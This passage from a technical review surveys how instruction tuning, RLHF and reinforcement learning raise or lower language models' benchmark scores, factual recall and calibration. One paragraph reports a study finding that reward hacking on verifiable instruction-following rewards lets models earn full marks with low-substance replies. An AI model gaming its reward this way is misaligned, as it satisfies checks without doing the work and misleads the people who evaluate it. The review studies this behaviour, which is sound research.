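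Facts that the base model doesn't know are a different case. If a training answer names an obscure poet's birthplace and the base model gives that name a probability of 0.001, training raises that probability as strongly as it raises the end marker's. The model may learn the birthplace, or it may learn to name some place whenever it doesn't know the right one.

### FLAN and the effect of model size

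Google's FLAN was the first large test of whether this kind of training helps on tasks outside the training data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 academic datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each, and sorted them into 12 types of task. To test translation, for example, they tuned a separate copy of a 137-billion-parameter base model on everything except the translation data.

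With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. GPT-3 is a different base model, however, so the comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative. These are three of the six translation results, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation:

| Translation | Base, no examples | Base, 5 examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, 9–11 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
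| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 |

Instruction tuning raised the French score by 28 points, but five examples in the base model's prompt raised it by almost as much. The base model could already translate French, so most of the gain came from indicating that it should. On English to Romanian, the base model with examples beat FLAN, whether or not FLAN was given examples too.

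The gains also depended on the kind of task. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks. Most of the seven ask for the end of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, which a base model already supplies, so an instruction adds little.

Wei and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Tuning raised the average score on unseen types of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, but they didn't test this explanation.

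Chung and colleagues extended this approach in 2022 with Flan-PaLM. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), they used 1,836 tasks, added step-by-step reasoning to the training data, and tuned models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The catalogue reports an average improvement of 9.4% for Google's largest models, but performance on some individual tasks may still have fallen.

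### Imitating a chatbot's style

After ChatGPT appeared, many developers tuned small open models on its replies instead of academic datasets, and some claimed their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations.

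About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal or better. But on MMLU, factual questions and programming problems, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but training on more conversations didn't.

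In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, and both wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's reply was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise would have had trouble telling which was more accurate.

The failure was specific to broad conversational data. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, accuracy on similar questions rose a lot and approached ChatGPT's. Because so few examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, much of the gain probably came from giving answers in the short form that the test's scoring accepts. Instruction tuning can therefore raise or lower a recall score without changing much of the factual information stored in the model.

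### Increasing the amount of instruction data

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on increasing amounts of the Tülu V2 mix, a collection of 326,154 examples and a predecessor of the Tülu 3 data. They tested each model on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with solved examples in the prompts. Both scores rose at first and then declined as the training set grew. Performance also declined for Llama 2 13B.

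Bad examples in the mix might have caused the decline, so Fu and colleagues scored every example with an automatic quality rater, kept only those above a threshold, and repeated the experiment. The scores still declined. Forgetting might also have been the cause, so they tried replay, mixing in an equal amount of pretraining-style text to keep training the model on it. This hardly reduced the decline.

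They concluded that neither explanation was likely to be the main cause. But the replay test is fairly weak, because the replayed text came from RedPajama, a public imitation of Llama's pretraining data, and a small sample may not keep the model from forgetting the facts that MMLU tests.

Fu and colleagues proposed instead that the model was learning quirks of the training set. To test this, they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine of them in turn, and kept one for validation. After each part, they divided the fall in training loss by the fall in validation loss. A ratio of 1 means that both losses fell equally, so what the model learned carried over to new examples. The ratio rose from about 1 to nearly 20, meaning that training loss was falling almost 20 times as much as validation loss. Late in training, most of the improvement came from rare words and symbols.

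This is good evidence that later training taught the model little that was general. It doesn't show that the quirks caused the decline on MMLU, and the ratio also becomes large automatically when validation loss stops improving. Fu and colleagues tested a remedy based on their idea by tuning four models on separate quarters of the data and averaging their weights. The averaged model beat ordinary tuning on all nine benchmarks, but averaging could help for other reasons, such as keeping the weights closer to the base model's.

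The decline was from a peak, and even after training on the full mix, Llama 2 7B scored higher than its base model on every benchmark. The results for two other base models were more mixed. This table shows the change from base to tuned model in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Baichuan 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | +3.4 | +3.6 | +5.8 |
| School and professional exams (MMLU) | +3.8 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
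| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | +4.9 | −1.4 | +4.5 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | +3.6 | +3.8 | −0.4 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | +1.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Reading (RACE) | +1.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +5.5 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +1.0 | −0.1 | +2.7 |

Most of the drops are small enough to be chance, but Baichuan's 2.2-point drop on MMLU is not, because that test has about 14,000 questions. Only hard reasoning improved by a large amount in all three models, and the training mix included about 50,000 examples with worked reasoning. Fu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might produce larger gains or drops.

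Factual recall can peak much earlier. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned five Llama models on short questions about places. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower at 1,920.

The choice of training facts also mattered. Ye and colleagues measured how reliably each base model could complete each fact, then built separate training sets from well-known and poorly known facts. Llama 3 8B answered 83% of the test questions about its best-known facts after training on 1,920 examples it had never completed correctly, and 93% after training on the same number of well-known examples. This fits the idea that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, although a set of short factual questions is much narrower than ordinary instruction data.

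### Newer comparisons with the base model

Recent comparisons don't show a general loss from tuning either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models know population statistics, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and income. It compared base and tuned versions of five models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B) on 94 tasks. The tuned version did at least as well as its base model in every family. Scores fell on some tasks, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma, but rose from zero on a larger number.

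The scoring makes that result more likely. A model that does no better than a crude guess on a task scores zero, so a score that starts at zero can only stay there or rise. The scores were also low throughout. On a subset of 63 tasks, always giving the population average would have scored 46 out of 100, better than any model tested. Some of the tuned models had also been through RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate instruction tuning.

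In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models consistently beat their tuned versions on grade-school maths when the prompt had no worked examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. The tuned models matched or overtook them once the prompt included examples, so they could evidently still do the maths. Base models also did better on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculation. The MedCalc result is more direct evidence of lost domain depth, but a single benchmark can't establish a general loss.

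The effect of specialised training also depends on the starting model, and most developers start with one that is already tuned. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three base models and their tuned versions on the same how-to instructions, then scored whether their procedures avoided critical mistakes. The base models' scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points, while the tuned models lost 1.2, 2.9 and 8.2 points. The tuned Olmo 3 7B lost the most, falling from 30.2 to 22.1, which is below the 24.9 its base model scored before this training. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the training teaches models to copy one reference procedure for each goal, while the score accepts any procedure that works.

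### Which skills rise and which vary

Instruction tuning most reliably improves the skills its training data covers and the ability to answer requests without examples in the prompt. Exam knowledge and factual recall rise in some experiments and fall in others.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, they trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. Maths data raised maths scores, and code data raised programming scores along with several others. Two general instruction sets, Alpaca and UltraChat, raised scores on most benchmarks. Data from the FLAN collection lowered them on most benchmarks, but not on a factual test that closely matched the training questions. FLAN answers average about 15 tokens in the Tülu V2 mix, compared with nearly 200 for shared ChatGPT conversations, and a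 model that learns to answer that briefly may stop working through problems.

Training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 brought no consistent advantage. The probability the base model already assigned to the training text predicted gains better, with more probable text giving larger gains. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found a similar pattern with a fixed base model. Training on answers from a version of that model trained by reinforcement learning led to better general reasoning than training on answers from Qwen3-14B, although both sources improved maths.

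Fu and colleagues' results with other training sets also show that the number of examples is a poor guide. All of these are for Llama 2 7B:

| Training data | Examples | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| LIMA, mostly forum answers | 1,000 | 46.7 | 39.5 |
| Code-Alpaca, programming | 20,022 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, general | 52,002 | 47.1 | 39.4 |
| Evol-Instruct, general | 70,000 | 47.2 | 42.4 |
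| Camel, maths and science | 109,740 | 44.7 | 40.4 |
| Baize, programming, medical and general questions | 158,183 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| Tülu V2 mix | 326,154 | 49.7 | 42.8 |

The largest set gave the best scores, so the decline within the Tülu experiment doesn't mean that small sets are always better. Camel and Baize, which have a lot of specialist content, were the only two sets to lower MMLU scores. The losses were only about a point, but they suggest that training on science or medical questions doesn't necessarily improve general exam results.

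Two other 2026 studies changed the training mix while keeping the base model fixed. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) selected training sources for each of three held-out tasks. On one task, the selected sources beat an even mix of all seven by about 12 points for Qwen3-32B and 14 for Mistral-24B. On another, selection made no clear difference for Qwen. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) added practice at predicting what programs do, without increasing the training budget. Scores on a related code-prediction test rose by 8.4 points for a 3B model and 3.6 for a 7B one. Grade-school maths scores fell by less than 2 points for both models, and harder maths scores rose by about 1.

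FLAN's finding that tuning hurts models of 8 billion parameters or fewer doesn't hold in general, since Llama 2 7B improved on all nine of Fu and colleagues' benchmarks. Size may still matter because it affects how capable the base model is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that training on long worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game could improve strong base models at maths, code and science, while weaker ones benefited less. The game contains no science, so the models must have learned something about how to work through a problem.

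## What RLHF and later reinforcement learning add and remove

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead reinforce anything in the model's own answers that raises the score, which could be accuracy, a confident tone or a tidy layout. If an ability doesn't affect the score on the training prompts, only the KL penalty helps preserve it, and only indirectly.

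### InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size, Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with three tuned versions. The first had only instruction tuning. The second, called PPO after the algorithm that updates the weights (proximal policy optimization), had instruction tuning and RLHF. The third, PPO-ptx, had both, plus extra training on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF. OpenAI called this third version InstructGPT.

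Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also met explicit constraints more often. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The public benchmarks were less flattering. These scores are for the 175B models with solved examples in the prompt:

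| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Passages that need arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
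| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The first four rows measure overlap with a reference answer or translation, and the last two give the percentage correct. Plain RLHF left the model 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation, but 10 points above it on RTE. The PPO-ptx run used less than 2% of the compute of GPT-3's pretraining, so even a short training stage can change scores substantially.

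The PPO models started from a separate version of the instruction-tuned model, not the one in the instruction-tuning column. That version was trained for two passes over the example answers instead of 16, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Some of the losses come from how the models phrased their answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The second most people were aged 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its nine words match, so an overlap score gives it 50 out of 100. Without examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model scored 15.8 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples the two were about level, so the tuned model could evidently still read the passage and do the arithmetic. The PPO model stayed 7.5 points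 below GPT-3 even with examples, and phrasing explains that gap less convincingly.

None of these benchmarks tests domain depth, and three of the six don't test factual recall because they supply the passage that contains the answer. The best-known example of an alignment tax is therefore mostly about reading and translation, and doesn't show whether RLHF made GPT-3 worse at medicine or law.

RLHF may neglect those fields because OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, so the reward model probably learned from few comparisons that depended on specialist knowledge. The mix of prompts may also explain some of the measured losses. About 46% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, while only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text, the skill that declined most. But rare prompt types did not always correspond to losses. Classification was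 nearly as rare (3.5%), yet performance on RTE, a classification task, improved.

### What the pretraining term repaired

PPO-ptx keeps the RLHF objective and adds one term to it:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

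Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$, and $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is the log probability the model assigns to it. Maximising this term is the same as continuing pretraining. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8 in the final models, and each update used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

The KL penalty is computed on the RLHF prompts, which contained little translation or reading comprehension. Pretraining text covers far more topics and styles, so adding it to the objective penalises updates that make the model worse at predicting text across that wider range.

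With examples in the prompt, the term brought the SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above it. DROP remained 2 points below GPT-3 and translation 3 points. Without examples, the term recovered much less of the loss. SQuADv2 stayed 4.5 points below GPT-3, and DROP rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5.

The pretraining term also lowered PPO's scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 175B GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the PPO model and 69% for PPO-ptx. For the 1.3B models, the figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so the pretraining term removed most of the smallest model's gain. A likely reason is that web text repeats many misconceptions, and a model has to imitate them to predict that text well.

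Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. Using the 1.3B model, they raised $\beta$ to as much as 100 times its normal value and measured drift from GPT-3. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell a lot. Setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more did restore the scores on both benchmarks.

The length of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

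### Model size and the GPT-4 exams

Researchers at Anthropic had already looked for this kind of loss in performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reports that steering models with a long prompt of example conversations, instead of RLHF, made small models worse at programming tests but didn't harm the largest ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) then found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many benchmarks. The scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when prompts had no examples and stayed level when prompts included them.

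The tax did not disappear as OpenAI's InstructGPT models grew. On SQuADv2 with examples, the PPO models scored below GPT-3 by 10.8 points at 1.3B, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at 175B. On translation, the gaps were 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points. The largest model lost the most on both tests. The two companies used different training data and mostly different benchmarks, so these results can't show why their models behaved differently.

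OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measures something closer to domain depth. It compares GPT-4's base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. This is good evidence against a large general loss of exam knowledge in that model. It is weaker evidence about any one field, since some exam scores rose and others fell.

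Calibration did get worse after RLHF. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. GPT-4's base model was close to this on part of MMLU, but after RLHF its probabilities were a much poorer guide to whether it was right. A hospital could therefore lose a useful way to decide which answers to double-check, even if the model's exam score stayed the same.

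### Olmo 3 after each training stage

*Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of post-training: Olmo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The Apertus developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, while the main Olmo recipes run it after. Comparing them could help separate the effect of a method from the effect of when it is applied, although the models also differ in other ways.

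Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In this table, SFT is instruction tuning on worked reasoning and RL is the final reinforcement learning stage. The last column shows the 32B model after RL continued from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL | 32B longer RL |
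|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Harder instruction following (IFBench) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
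| Advanced science (GPQA) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised recall by about 4 points at both sizes and lowered instruction following by 2 to 3. RL then raised IFEval by 8 to 12 points and lowered recall by 1 point at 7B and 5 points at 32B. MMLU held steady or rose throughout. These results don't fit a trade of depth for instruction following and recall, which would raise the first three rows together and lower MMLU and GPQA.

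Random variation in the tests can't explain the changes in recall. When the developers tested the same models repeatedly, PopQA scores typically varied by about 0.2 points, far less than a 5-point drop. Scores typically varied by 0.9 points on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA, so the GPQA changes are too small to interpret. A second training run might still have produced different results.

The table also starts at SFT, so it doesn't show how the base model compared. It contains no separate test of medicine or law, although MMLU includes some questions on both.

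The mix of prompts in the RL data explains much of the result. Of roughly 105,000 prompts, about 30,000 asked for replies that met explicit constraints, another 30,000 were maths problems, and the rest were code and general chat. The constraints included types taken from IFEval, so the model had trained on the kinds of instructions used in that test. None of the four areas targeted recall of obscure facts, although developers can reward correct facts in the same way.

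The drop in instruction following after DPO is harder to explain. For each prompt, the developers paired a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B. In an earlier experiment with a 7B model, this training raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9 but lowered IFEval from 79.7 to 75.2. The 32B model scores 87.4 on IFEval and the 0.6B model 62.3, so the pairs are very unlikely to have generally favoured answers that ignored instructions. Supervised training on the same preferred answers lowered all ten scores.

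DPO also changed the effect of RL. When the developers went straight from SFT to RL, the GPQA score fell from 45.8 to 42.7. With DPO in between, the final score was 50.2. Each figure comes from a single run on a noisy test, so the 3.1-point drop might be chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the two routes probably isn't.

The gains from RL were smaller in *Tülu 3*, which also applied it after DPO. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.0 to 43.7 for the 8B model and from 62.3 to 63.0 for the 70B model. IFEval scores improved at both sizes. The developers picked the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which makes the 8B gains on those two tests look slightly better than they would on fresh tests.

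### A narrow DPO experiment with uneven losses

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used DPO on a 4B Qwen model that had already learned several tasks involving company filings. Most of the preference pairs favoured a detailed answer of about 200 words over a shorter one without its figures and dates. Yuan then tested three tasks that require an exact output, and repeated the training eight times:

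| Task | Change after DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a filing | −0.6 |
| Write a correctly formatted request to a search tool | −3.5 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | −30 |

The sorting task requires only a label, which is much shorter than a 200-word answer. Partway through training, the model often broke the required format. It later made fewer format errors, but it gave more and more labels that were valid but wrong, so formatting errors explain only part of the drop in performance.

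At one point in training, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under a strict comparison, which nearly caused a false alarm. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accepting both forms raised accuracy to 98.8%.

Yuan's objective included an extra loss term that rewarded the model for keeping the preferred answers probable. It seems to have worked for those answers, whose probability barely changed, but it didn't protect the sorting task, which never appeared in the preference data. PPO-ptx had a better chance of protecting unrelated skills because its extra term used general text. Yuan didn't train a version without the extra term, so we can't tell how much Yuan's term helped. Results from one small model on three tasks also may not carry over to a general assistant.

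### When reasoning training reduces instruction following

Olmo 3's RL stage improved maths and instruction following together because it rewarded both. Many reasoning models train mainly on maths, where the reward depends only on the final answer, so a reply that ignores a request to avoid commas can still get full marks.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF to measure the effect. It has 420 maths problems, from grade school to olympiad level, and adds one, two or three constraints to each, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A reply passes only if it meets every constraint. The researchers then trained several base models on maths in different ways. These are the results for two general Qwen2.5 models, in percent:

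| Training | 1.5B: constraints met | 1.5B: maths | 7B: constraints met | 7B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL only | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL only, with a format reward | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The clearest case is the 7B model, whose maths score more than doubled while the share of its replies that met every constraint fell by half. Nearly all of that fall came from SFT on long reasoning, and adding RL afterwards made almost no further difference. RL alone reduced the share by less.

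The other results are weaker than the paper's phrase "fundamental tension" suggests. The changes in the 1.5B column were at most 2 points, which could easily be chance with 420 problems. Two maths-specialised base models started at 9 to 10% and also lost only 1 or 2 points. The starting scores are so low that luck may account for some of them, since a base model that stops after one line will satisfy a word limit by accident.

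One recipe in the table largely avoids the loss. It uses a format reward, which gives the model a small bonus for marking off its reasoning from its answer. With this reward, the 7B model gained 11 points in maths and lost 1.5 in constraint following, which is within the noise. The 1.5B model gained 10 points in maths and scored slightly higher than its base model in constraint following.

Response length seems to be part of the explanation. Fu, Gu and colleagues continued RL on a small DeepSeek reasoning model and capped the length of its replies during training. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, maths scores rose from 36.1% to 40.0% and constraint following barely changed (17.1% to 16.9%). When they doubled the cap, maths improved no further and constraint following fell to 14.3%. The researchers suggest that the model attends less to a constraint at the start of the prompt after thousands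 of tokens of reasoning.

A test without retraining supports this. When the researchers repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met every constraint 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model was already able to follow constraints it had been missing. However, its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

The benchmark's results for 23 finished reasoning models don't show a trade-off. Qwen3-14B had the highest score for following constraints and one of the highest for maths, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was near the bottom on both. The comparison shows that a model can be relatively good at both, but it can't rule out a trade-off within one training run because these models differ in much more than reasoning training.

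### Training on one skill before another

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on maths alone and, separately, on instruction following alone, to test how each affects the other. After maths training, the average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 points. IFEval attaches its constraints to ordinary requests, where long mathematical working is less likely to interfere, which may explain the apparent conflict with MathIF.

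The share of prompts on which the model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points, a loss that the average did not show. The model had become more consistent, succeeding every time on some prompts and failing every time on others. A second base model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern.

Training on instruction following made the model worse at maths. As training went on, the model increasingly opened its replies with an answer instead of working through the problem, and it solved fewer competition problems within 32 attempts. Its token probabilities changed most at the first token. When the researchers controlled how replies began, success at maths changed too, which suggests that training had mainly changed the model's choice of approach and had not erased its ability to reason.

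This matters for any later training because of how the usual RL algorithm learns. It generates a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$. In the version that Olmo 3 uses, the learning signal for answer $i$ is:

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a signal of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

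Wei, Su and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on instruction following and then maths. After 20 steps of maths training, the share of problems with both right and wrong answers had fallen from 33.6% to 1.6%. The model solved 48% of the problems every time and failed 51% every time, so it had almost nothing left to learn from.

When the model was trained on maths first, later training on instruction following removed much of its gain in maths. A strong KL penalty mostly prevented this loss but also produced the smallest gains in instruction following. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Before training an assistant further on dosing problems, a hospital should check how often the assistant solves them in repeated attempts, because this kind of training has no correct answers to reinforce on a problem the assistant never solves.

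Other experiments have improved instruction following without harming reasoning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts. The model's scores rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on a set of 500 maths problems and by about 4 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The reward came from a language model that graded each reply against a checklist. A checklist can cover a reply's substance as well as its format, which may explain why maths scores didn't fall. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) started from reasoning models and used their own internal signals as the reward. Instruction following improved, and the models maintained their reasoning performance.

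Higher instruction-following scores can be misleading. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that even leading models could get full marks with replies that had little substance. In publicly released checkpoints, RL on checkable constraints raised the share of constraints met but lowered response quality. Olmo 3's longer RL run fits this finding, since its IFBench score rose by 20 points while its score on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the whole reply, fell by 5. Yoon and colleagues largely prevented the decline by adding a reward bonus based on how probable the response was, so training on constraints doesn't inevitably lower quality.

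### OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2's writing

Developers occasionally acknowledge this kind of loss in a commercial model. In January 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.2 wrote worse prose than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity is limited, it sometimes neglects one thing to focus on another.

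This admission is about priorities and doesn't establish that training on code made the prose worse. Prose can get worse because a team collects too little good writing data, even if coding and writing don't conflict. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 may also differ in size and pretraining, and OpenAI hasn't published the base models needed for a paired comparison. Altman expected later versions to write better than GPT-4.5, which makes sense only if OpenAI thinks one model can be good at both coding and writing.

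## Factual recall

Most recall tests don't distinguish between the causes of a wrong answer, so a lower score after post-training doesn't show which cause became more common. A model that gives the wrong area for Lake Constance may never have stored the figure during pretraining, or it may have stored it but fail to produce it for this wording of the question. It may also have guessed where a more cautious model would have said that it didn't know.

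### Stored, reachable and attempted facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the missing fact, then had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions. For example, two might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight answers to each question, and a model passed if more than half were right.

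By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about 25–34% of them. When the models could reason first, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11–12%.

The scoring exaggerates that gap. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two storage tests, but as able to recall it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test or question, it would appear to store 99% of facts and recall 66%. At 80%, the figures would be 96% and 41%. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% from popular ones, but of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6%. The scoring alone could produce much of that pattern.

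The effect of reasoning is better evidence that models store facts they don't normally produce. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed when answering directly, but no more than 20% of the facts that the storage tests had not detected. The models had no documents to consult, so most of the recovered facts must already have been in their weights.

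A model may also store a fact for some tasks but not others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. Facts that a model learned in one format often failed to transfer to another, and different parameters could encode the same fact for different tasks. Post-training could therefore make a model worse at answering a question about a fact without making it worse at completing a sentence that states the fact.

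How often a model attempts an answer can change its score just as much. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on factual questions, half of which it couldn't answer beforehand. It then attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the training answers for the unfamiliar half with "I don't know", the model attempted only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Accuracy therefore rose by 19 points if only attempted questions are counted, but fell by 7 points, to 36.3%, if all questions are.

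### The gap between Gemma 3 and its base model

Some of the most direct evidence that post-training can reduce recall comes from a contest at AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026). *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes the third-place system. Contestants had to fill in six kinds of fact, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The rules (AKBC, 2026) banned search, outside data and further training, and limited each system to 32 billion parameters.

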